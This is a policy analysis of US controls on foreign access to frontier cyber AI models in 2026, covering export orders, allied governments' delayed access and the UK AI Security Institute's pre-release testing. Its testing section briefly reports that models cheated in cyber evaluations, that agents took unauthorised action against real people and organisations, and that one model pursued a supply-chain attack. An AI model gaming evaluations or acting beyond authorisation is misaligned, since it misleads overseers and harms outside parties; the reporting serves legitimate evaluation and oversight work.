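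Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested instead that each answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop some other controlled item. This avoids the difficulty about release, because the user does receive the answer. It would also limit the controls to dangerous answers. But Lutnick's letter applied its requirement to the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to develop.

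Commerce has a much stronger legal case for controlling access to the weights. A Harvard Law Review essay argues that giving a foreign employee direct access to them is probably a release of technology. That would justify restrictions on some of Anthropic's engineers, but it does little to justify cutting off a ministry that only sends requests. The essay also considers sanctions law as an alternative. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them protects the free flow of "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

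On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

### Rules for weights and chips

US export regulations once covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, under the AI Diffusion Rule that the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, a level that the Bureau of Industry and Security believed no model had yet reached. Exporting such weights to any country would have required a licence, with a presumption of refusal outside a list of favoured countries. Weights that their maker had published were exempt. The rule covered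 transfers of weights, and it is unclear whether it would have applied to a customer who only sent requests to a model.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed the entry for model weights. The replacement rule restricts remote access to advanced chips. It requires a licence to supply them to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can become subject to the requirement if the data centre changes how it uses them.

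Unlike the June order, this control has a published threshold, names the countries it targets and is open to public comment. It also concerns the ability to train and run models rather than permission to use somebody else's. But it may still matter for hosted models. WilmerHale notes that the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the regulations. If the bureau's new interpretation stands, Commerce will find it easier to argue that the regulations cover other remote services, such as access to Mythos.

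Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could write a proper rule for models by identifying the technical features that worry it and publishing a temporary entry on the control list, so that every developer knows the threshold. An allied government could then see in advance whether a model would need a licence, and could negotiate an exemption. Under the method used in June, the government would have to wait for a letter addressed to another party.

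### Control by request

OpenAI also launched its next model under government limits, though no export order was reported. On 26 June, the day Lutnick granted Mythos 5 a partial exemption, the company announced that it was launching GPT-5.6 first with a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to. It called this a short-term step and expected broader availability within weeks.

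It is unclear how much say the government had in choosing those partners. OpenAI said their participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean it just sent officials a list. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the federal government had vetted them, amid pressure on the company from the administration. PYMNTS described them as a handful of US companies and organisations with White House approval. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly complained that day about "the government picking the customers", so he seems to have thought officials were doing more than receiving a list.

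The government benefits from making a request instead of issuing an order because a request needs no statute and leaves outsiders little to challenge in court. Legion LegalTech could sue over a Commerce letter, but a foreign ministry that did not get GPT-5.6 in June could only complain about OpenAI's decision, and OpenAI had no obligation to provide the model. The White House cyber office has since reportedly made another informal request, about British testers, which concerned Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Since October, Anthropic and the US government have also jointly reviewed applicants for Anthropic's highest access tier.

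The companies are formally free to refuse, but OpenAI received its request while two models from its main rival, Anthropic, were switched off. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic's investors would have to consider the government's ability to turn off its models at will.

### The unpublished review framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June was supposed to formalize this cooperation. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through burdensome regulation. Developers may offer the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR Group, *Artificial Intelligence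 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final text also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted.

Agencies had 60 days to work out the details. In July the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) found that they had released no procedures, standards or definitions. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. The think tank calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and the unknowns included which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

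That last uncertainty matters most to US allies. If only the US government gets access during the 30 days, a foreign testing institute may not see a new model until there is little time left to change it. If "trusted partners" can include foreign agencies, those agencies may get access next. The order settles neither point, so allied governments cannot plan until they see the rules.

Lutnick has used the language of licensing, although the executive order did not require Fable 5 to be approved. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his post on X about the end of the June controls, in which he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

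On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and audits. The same day he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", an order that puts no obligations on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first review by a committee of their boards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These milestones concern how safely the companies run their models and don't address which foreigners may use them.

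### The security case

A government that believed a hostile intelligence service was about to get a model like Mythos could not responsibly wait for rulemaking. Cutting off access later would not undo the damage, since an attacker who has spent a week using the model to search for flaws keeps the ones he found. A restriction imposed too early can at least be lifted, as this one was.

Letting companies decide alone also has weaknesses. They know less than the intelligence agencies about who is seeking access, and they earn money from every customer they admit. Anthropic partly agrees, and wrote in its protest of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

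The evidence for this order is thinner. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match the results in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a strong interest in that finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers also judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The Next Web, citing anonymous sources, relays a suggestion that officials feared a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the gap. If Kimi could match the reported results, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 did little to stop them from getting the same results. Officials may have worried about what else the method would make possible, though Lutnick did not explain this in his letter.

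Nationality was a poor test of danger. The order barred Britain's AISI, which had just helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but it did not bar an American extortionist. The restriction applied to Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

### Objections to government selection

Altman thought extensive safety testing was reasonable and objected only to the government's role in choosing who could buy. He has a commercial interest here, and OpenAI's own criteria for choosing who can use its cyber models leave much to its reviewers' judgment. A foreign agency that OpenAI turns down may know no more about why than one that the US government keeps off a list. Still, the companies have published criteria and an application form, while Lutnick's annex came with neither.

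John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a US free speech group, told Reuters, speaking about American companies, that nobody knew how the government had picked the organisations on the Mythos list or why it had left out the rest. He thought the arrangement gave the government too much power and raised questions about the rule of law. Lawyers at Spencer Fane noted that the letter of 30 June also sets no criteria for bringing the controls back and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. An American firm can complain to its representative in Congress, but a foreign government has to rely on diplomacy, and Washington can withdraw any access granted that way at any time.

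Many AI companies' standard terms excuse the provider from supplying the service if a government order prevents it, but the customer usually still has to pay, according to Solicitors Journal (2026).

Other critics argue that the policy is self-defeating. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan aimed to spread American AI around the world, and Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, accused the administration of wrecking that strategy by barring foreigners from the best American models. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, considered the partial release of 26 June a practical interim step. But she warned that the longer US companies lack a system for releasing new models widely, the more likely China is to catch up.

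Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is more measured in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He expects Chinese models, especially open ones, to become an attractive backup for some uses. But he thinks no other country, including China, is close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider. That seems right for the short term, because a government that needs the strongest cyber model this year has few options outside San Francisco, and US officials know this.

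### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried before to keep powerful software from foreigners, using export controls in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption, which scrambles messages and payments to keep them private. The policy failed, and encryption programs spread around the world. The most famous was PGP, whose author came under investigation for exporting munitions. Once anyone could get equivalent software elsewhere, the controls put American companies at a disadvantage with no real security benefit. Ordinary web connections now use encryption that would have been illegal to export then.

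Solicitors Journal finds two important differences between controls on AI models and the earlier controls on PGP. Once a foreigner had a copy of PGP, neither its author nor the government could take it back or stop it working, whereas Anthropic keeps Mythos on servers it controls and can cut off access. PGP also ran on a home computer, while a frontier model usually needs a data centre, so even someone who stole the weights would need the resources of a large company or a state to use them. A control on a hosted model can therefore take effect immediately and completely, as it did for customers of Fable 5.

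Neither difference helps much against the users Lutnick named, Chinese and Russian military intelligence, which have state backing and could find the hardware. The comparison with PGP is closer for open-weight models, because they too stay with whoever downloads them. The US government has largely accepted this. The January 2025 rule exempted published weights because, according to Reddie, nobody can practically contain them after publication. The August 2026 framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In that article, a lobbyist says the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen.

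How long a control on a closed model remains useful therefore depends on how far open models lag behind it. AISI estimated that lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks. In that time, defenders with access can fix many flaws before attackers get a comparable tool, but foreign defenders shut out by the control lose that chance to prepare.

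## What allied governments received, and how late

Most of the allied bodies publicly known to have access use OpenAI's models. Anthropic's have been harder to get. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, got GPT-6 Astra about a week after OpenAI launched it in September 2026. ENISA waited three months for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and by then Anthropic had released a newer version to other organisations.

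### The EU's wait for Mythos

EU institutions took an interest in Mythos Preview as soon as Anthropic announced it. In April, CERT-EU, the team that protects the institutions' own networks, described the model as a generational jump in writing attacks without human help. Its post, *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, added that flaws in internet-facing software had given attackers their most damaging way into EU institutions for the second year running, and that Mythos is good at finding such flaws. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament pressed for ENISA to test the new models, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra*.

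After lobbying from the EU, Anthropic proposed in late May to give ENISA access, according to a Bloomberg story in Business Standard. Press reports based on unnamed sources then counted ENISA among the roughly 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing on 2 June. But the agency did not get the model, because the two sides could not agree on the type and extent of its access. On 12 June the US export control order barred all foreigners from Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, but foreign institutions' access remained unresolved. On 1 July Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

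Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. The formal controls had lasted 18 days, less than a fifth of the time between the Glasswing expansion and that confirmation. Negotiations over terms and Anthropic's consultations with Washington about foreign partners took up the rest, but the published accounts do not show how much each added to the delay.

The reports also disagree about when the talks began. The headline of BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) refers to five months of negotiations, which would mean they started in April, but the article dates them from June. Bloomberg's account, the most detailed, falls between the two, with an offer in late May followed by a dispute.

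Punto Informatico and BDM both present the access as an early use of the EU's AI Act, which since 2 August has let the Commission request access to the riskiest models. Regnier instead credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". The new power may have added pressure to reach a deal, but his words describe a negotiated agreement.

### What the EU had in the meantime

ENISA had a strong cyber model for at least part of the summer. In May the Commission was discussing access with OpenAI, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI then offered it GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version trained to refuse fewer security requests, which Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish bank BBVA and other European companies were also getting, according to Devdiscourse's *OpenAI Strengthens European Cybersecurity with New AI Models*. By 1 July the EU had access to the model, according to Regnier.

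Tests by AISI suggest that this was a good substitute for the first Mythos. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* reports that GPT-5.5, on which the cyber version is based, averaged 71.4% on the institute's hardest set of hacking puzzles. Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. AISI also had both models try a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, but the difference means little with so few attempts.

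These scores do not cover Mythos 5, which came out in June. Even within Mythos Preview, a newer version did better in AISI's second round of tests than the earlier version had in the first. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it limited the early release to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Europe therefore had access to neither company's latest model in the last days of June. In its July action plan, published by the Council of the EU, the EU acknowledged that frontier cyber capabilities are "mainly developed outside" the Union, but said that available models, including open ones, could already improve Europe's defences.

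OpenAI was much quicker to share its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. ENISA already had the model when Regnier announced the Mythos agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The agency can therefore compare the two companies' models on the same code, which has some value even where their scores are similar, since they may well miss different flaws.

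### Other governments

Public information about other countries is much patchier. Muncaster's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (2026) reports that British government departments used frontier models in hackathons to find more than 400 vulnerabilities. The June order shut out Australia's security agencies, among others. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, thought it wrong to withhold Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to the article, the administration partly reversed the ban after a couple of months. The legal controls ended much sooner, so "a couple of months" may refer to how long foreign partners waited in practice.

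The table lists the cases with some public record. "By" before a date means the recipient had access on that date and may have had it earlier.

| Government or body | Who asked | Model | Use | Offered or announced | Obtained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (ENISA) | European Commission; 30 members of the European Parliament | Mythos 5 | Defensive, according to press reports; "testing", according to the Commission | Late May, before Mythos 5 existed | By 10 September | Business Standard; Punto Informatico |
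| EU | European Commission | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Finding vulnerabilities | May | By 1 July | Devdiscourse; Axios |
| EU (ENISA) | | GPT-6 Astra | Testing | | About a week after its September launch | Punto Informatico |
| NATO's communications agency | | OpenAI's cyber models | Protecting allied networks | 17 November | By 17 November | Yeni Şafak |
| Germany, France and Poland (national cyber agencies) | | OpenAI's cyber models | Finding and fixing flaws | | By 17 November | OpenAI |
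| Ukraine | | OpenAI's tools | Protecting civilian infrastructure | | By 17 November | Yeni Şafak |
| United Kingdom (government departments) | | Frontier models | Finding flaws in government systems | | By 15 June | Muncaster |
| Australia | A US congresswoman, on its behalf | Mythos | | | | HeadTopics |
| United Arab Emirates | An assistant foreign minister, for a part in setting the controls | | | | | Axios |
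| Canada | | | | | | |
| India | | | | | | |
| Japan | | | | | | |
| South Korea | | | | | | |

A government with a blank cell may still have access. Anthropic had admitted about 200 institutions in 15 countries before the June order, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), and it has named few of them. A Japanese or Canadian agency could be among them without any public announcement. Some governments may prefer not to announce their access, because attackers would learn from an announcement that an agency has just started looking for its own weaknesses.

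More public bodies may have received OpenAI's models since the autumn. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announces a $1 billion subsidy programme that will offer cheaper access, training and technical support in the United States and abroad. It also includes a separate scheme called Daybreak for America.

### What a delay of 100 days means

The length of ENISA's wait depends on the starting date. By 10 September, 156 days had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 93 since it launched Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) evidently counts from the launch of Mythos 5. The most useful starting date is probably 2 June, 100 days before 10 September, because ENISA had reportedly been accepted by then and other organisations admitted that day could start work once they met Anthropic's security requirements.

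AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete without help, measured by the time a human expert would need. This helps translate days into capability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 4.7 months, or about 143 days. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 1.6 over 100 days (2^(100/143)). If the best model in early June could do a job that takes an expert ten hours, the best model in September could do one that takes sixteen. Counting from the April announcement instead gives a factor of about 2.1.

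This calculation only illustrates the pace of change. Later models exceeded AISI's February trend, so the true factor was probably higher. A doubling time of four months, for example, would make it about 1.8. But a model that can handle tasks 1.6 times as long will not necessarily find 1.6 times as many flaws. ENISA also had GPT-5.5-Cyber for at least ten of those fourteen weeks, so it was less far behind than the dates for Mythos suggest.

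ENISA spent the summer negotiating for access to an Anthropic model. Nine days before the Commission confirmed that access, Anthropic released a better model, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA was not going to get.

The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an opinion article from June, explains why being one version behind could matter so much in cybersecurity. If an attacker has version 5 and the defender only version 4, one additional flaw found by the newer model may be enough for a break-in. That risk depends on the attacker having version 5, and a criminal group could not simply sign up for Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026. ENISA's delay therefore mattered mainly because it reduced the time to prepare before attackers got something comparable.

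Estimates differ on how long open-weight models will take to match frontier models. ENISA (2026) expected in July that they might do so within 9 to 12 months, which would be April 2027 at the earliest. On that estimate, the agency still had more than half a year to work with Mythos 5 before attackers could download an equivalent. AISI's figure of a four- to seven-month lag on cyber tasks implies a shorter wait. If that lag applies to Mythos Preview, open models would match it between August and November 2026, and attackers could have had an equivalent at about the time ENISA got Mythos 5. AISI's figure rests on measurements, though of other models, and defenders would be unwise to plan on ENISA's longer estimate.

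### Flaws that only some people know about

Suppose a bank with access to Mythos finds a serious flaw in its mail server software. It tells the vendor, and the same day it can restrict access to its own server and watch for attacks. A ministry that runs the same software but has no access to the model learns of the flaw only when the vendor releases a fix. If a hostile intelligence service finds the flaw before then, only the bank has even partial protection.

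Under Anthropic's rules, this period can last up to 135 days (90 plus a further 45) from the report to the vendor until mandatory disclosure, according to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*. A flaw reported on 2 June could therefore stay secret until 15 October, five weeks after the Commission confirmed ENISA's access. Sonatype sells tools for securing software, so it benefits from alarm about flaws, but the deadlines are easy to check. When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, it published 14 hashes, short codes calculated from its unpublished reports. It can use these to prove later what it had found without revealing the details now. Early in the programme, more than 99% of the model's findings were still under this kind of commitment, by Anthropic's count.

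Keeping a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it is normal practice, and publishing it earlier would mostly help attackers. Mythos makes this secrecy more contentious because it finds so many flaws at once and because a private company decides which governments can use it to look for them.

The British hackathons give some idea of what a government can do with the tools. By mid-June, the departments had found and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities, though Muncaster does not say how serious they were.

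### Whether vendors' fixes are enough

One could argue that ENISA's access hardly matters, because Microsoft, Google and the other vendors in Glasswing send their fixes to all their users. For widely used software, Europe probably gains more from Microsoft having Mythos than from ENISA having it, since ENISA cannot fix Windows itself.

But the vendor has to write the fix and the user has to install it, and both steps are slow. Christopher Robinson, chief security architect at the Open Source Security Foundation, told Infosecurity Magazine that open-source maintainers used to struggle with worthless AI-generated reports. Since spring 2026, they have instead been flooded with genuine ones. As a result, more flaws than before are known to someone but not yet fixed.

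Installing fixes is often no faster. In an ENISA survey of EU companies that manage IT services for other organisations, 45% needed over three months to install urgent fixes on their critical systems (Help Net Security, *EU cyber scores look healthy*, 2026). Attackers can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within days, sometimes hours, so releasing a fix may increase the danger for anyone who is slow to install it. Automatic updates would help, but they can break the systems they are meant to protect.

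These figures weaken both the argument that vendors' fixes are enough and the complaint about ENISA's delay. An agency that gets Mythos 100 days earlier gains little if its IT provider takes three months to install a patch. *Frontier AI and the next phase of software vulnerability defence* (2026), a post by the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, argues that Europe should treat rapid patching as part of its critical infrastructure. CERT-EU gave similar advice in April, telling defenders that they could make real progress by using AI systematically in their daily work, and that what mattered was how quickly they adopted it.

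The delay probably mattered most for software that governments write or commission for themselves, such as tax systems and health registers, because the Glasswing vendors' fixes do not cover it. A public body in Europe could use GPT-5.5-Cyber on such software if OpenAI approved the request, and in AISI's tests the model performed about as well as the first Mythos.

No one can say how many flaws the EU missed. OpenUK, a British open-source organisation, cautions that the AI companies' totals are largely self-reported and hard to compare. ENISA kept its official threat level at "substantial" for the two years to July 2026, but Help Net Security notes that the rating does not yet take AI into account, so it cannot be used to measure the damage either.

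### NATO before and after Ankara

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Commerce lifted its controls. The official programme was expected to barely mention access to AI models, according to Stanciuc, who drew on a Politico report, but the issue caused tension outside it. US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the civilian cyber agency CISA, had been testing Mythos for defence and espionage. In one US government test, the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems within hours. At first, only a few other countries, including the UK, could evaluate it. European governments were demanding access while building their own military AI.

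The test on classified systems must have worried the other allies, because their secret networks probably run much of the same commercial software and few of them could carry out the same check. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, was more optimistic and argued that allies can also use whatever adversaries can, provided they move first. In July 2026 allies could not always move first, because they needed permission from Anthropic and, in practice, from Washington to use Mythos.

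On 17 November, four months after the summit, OpenAI announced during a NATO technology conference in Izmir that the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) was using its cyber models. According to Yeni Şafak, NATO's use had reached up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting the text the models read and wrote. This suggests routine work on a large scale, though a token count doesn't show how many flaws the agency's staff found. OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, an exercise in which participants built and tested AI agents for cyber operations.

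The NCIA runs networks for NATO's core institutions, and its agreement with OpenAI does not automatically cover the networks of member states. France, Germany and Poland have their own arrangements with the company. A smaller ally would need its own arrangement or would have to rely on advice from allies that have one.

The NCIA's director general, Dylan Browne, said the agency would study its usage and costs so that it could compare competing products. A second supplier would also be useful if the first had to switch off its model at short notice, as Anthropic did in June.

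### Pax Silica and the price of partnership

In the last full week of June, while the export order was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led arrangement to secure the supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Axios pointed out that Washington wanted Europe's help with the materials and components that AI depends on while keeping European governments away from the best models. The article mentions no promise of access to models in exchange for joining.

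By August, the State Department had warned 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives, according to a leaked letter reported in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the letter is genuine, a country that joins an American initiative must now give up cooperation with the second-largest AI power. It would also become more dependent on a supplier that had cut off its access two months earlier.

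The administration believes allies must contribute to America's lead in AI if they want to share in it. President Trump told Axios that the US was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way as a place for entrepreneurs. He also criticised Britain for leaving North Sea energy untapped on environmental grounds. American companies and investors paid for these models, and US officials see little reason to hand them to governments that they think regulate American companies heavily and build few of their own. In June, White House spokesman Kush Desai gave a less transactional reason for the restrictions, telling Axios that the administration was weighing innovation against security concerns that "affect both the United States and our allies".

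The second reason has some merit, because each additional agency with access to Mythos gives spies another place from which to misuse it, and a leak would hurt the allies too. David Wroe, who works on AI security at the Australian organisation Good Ancestors, told Lori Trahan's interviewers that Australia obviously wants to be first in line, but that he understood why US companies and officials were being careful. The first reason has little to do with security, since whether Britain drills in the North Sea does not affect how safely its cyber agency would handle a restricted model.

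The allies want a say in the rules. Omran Sharaf, the United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister for science and technology, told Axios that the US should include its trusted partners in the process, so that they all apply similar standards to these technologies. The alternative, he said, was "something that gets imposed". This is a larger request than ENISA's. An agency with a place in Glasswing may still lose the model, but a government that helped write the controls could argue against the next order before it took effect. Washington would have to give up some freedom of action and decide which partners it trusts, and those might not include both the Emirates and Denmark.

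At the start of July, an EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope of a technology dialogue that was to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Regnier said that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". This position protects the AI Act but rules out the concession that the US administration would probably value most.

Trahan thinks the US should give its allies access in its own interest, because it relies on them for intelligence. She wants Western countries to share a common set of AI tools, with priority for the Five Eyes. Australia might also have something to offer in return, because it is one of a handful of countries that Anthropic is considering for new data centres to train its models. The data centres would give Australia some leverage over Anthropic, but no legal protection from a US export order.

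Allied markets are also valuable to the companies. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says that 80% of its consumer use is outside the United States. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, warns that other countries' frustration with US technology and their ambitions to develop their own AI were already growing, and that both hinder American exports. But a boycott would hurt Anthropic less than it would hurt a government that needs a strong cyber model now, and Anthropic did not want the June order.

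Past American practice with military technology suggests that allies get better terms once they no longer need American help. According to The Straits Times, the United States stopped helping Britain's nuclear weapons programme after the Second World War and resumed in the 1950s, when Britain had developed its own technology. With fighter aircraft, the United States kept the F-22 and sold its allies the F-35. ENISA's position in September looked similar to the fighter example, with Mythos 5 for ENISA and Mythos 5.1 for organisations that Anthropic had verified.

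A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments were pragmatically deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they could, and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells AI models and stands to gain if governments look for alternatives to American suppliers, but European governments were already doing much the same.

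## Pre-release testing by the UK's AI Security Institute

ENISA sought Mythos 5 to look for flaws in European systems, whereas AISI, the British testing institute, wants models to judge their dangers before launch. The leading American developers had cooperated with AISI since its early days, but in September 2026 Anthropic released a model without letting it test the model first. Later that month, the press reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to make the institute wait.

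### How the tests work

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. AISI itself calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI a voluntary collaboration. In April 2024, AISI and its American counterpart agreed to share access to models, and late that year they published their first joint evaluations, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI later added research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

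The company developing a model gives AISI a version that may still change before launch. In November 2025, AISI examined a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. It tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI launched that model in mid-November, so it had only days to act on anything AISI found.

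AISI tests whether models could help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks, how well they act on their own, and whether their safeguards hold. The tests of attack capability and autonomy often require a version with the safeguards switched off. If a model refuses to attack a simulated network, the testers can't tell whether it could have succeeded. This matters because somebody who finds a jailbreak or steals the weights gets the model's full ability. AISI tests the safeguards by switching them back on and trying to defeat them.

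AISI tests hacking skills with both short and long tasks. One set of 70 short tasks ranges from problems suited to a novice, such as a data analyst with little security knowledge, to problems for experts. AISI gives each model five attempts at every task. The long tasks take place on cyber ranges, where the model works alone through many steps towards a goal such as obtaining protected data.

The score depends partly on how long AISI lets the model work. In its April tests of Mythos Preview, AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on a range, and the model was still making progress as it approached that limit. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the attempt showed little about its skill with the equipment.

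In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can look more skilled than it is, so testers have to check what it did as well as whether it succeeded. AISI has published a tool, Transect, that helps them follow a long evaluation run and check their interpretation of it against the record.

The tests can be dangerous too. During a comparison of two ranges, involving seven models and 122 runs, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI itself disclosed the incident. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). By then it had also tightened the security of its testing.

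Companies can use testers' findings to fix their safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer work on GPT-6 Astra. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of AISI's parent department, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release evaluations. The public usually gets the results later. AISI published its main cyber findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch.

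### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic launched a new model, again split into Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. It limited Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad. AISI did not get the model. About a week later the *Financial Times* reported that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had given access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's account of the report.

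Anyone, including AISI, could use Fable 5.1. AISI's staff could therefore try to defeat the public safeguards, but only once attackers could do the same. The staff could not measure what the model would do with the safeguards off.

Anthropic published its own test results on launch day, and an outside check could have strengthened several of its judgments. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It also rated the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour as low, up from very low, because of recent incidents in cyber evaluations.

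The model did have some outside testing. METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's about how far the model could automate AI research. That is a different question from whether the model could help with weapons or hacking, which AISI also studies.

A British government source told the *Financial Times* that national security officials feared the start of a trend in which AISI would no longer get the most advanced models. Some in the government suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US administration's request, though Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the report in Russian, stresses that nobody had confirmed this. The newspaper had already reported in August that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates British ministries, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks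 of losing access to the newest models.

A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave the same example in a letter to Liam Byrne, the chair of a parliamentary committee, and acknowledged that AISI had not had access to Anthropic's model.

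### The White House request

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Two days later Politico reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ONCD, the White House cyber office, had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to comment and the White House did not reply.

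A senior administration official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before the models went to partners. "This has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out," the official said. Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release three weeks earlier. The official's account is consistent with that test if US agencies had finished with Astra first and OpenAI had left enough time for the British tests. Otherwise, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

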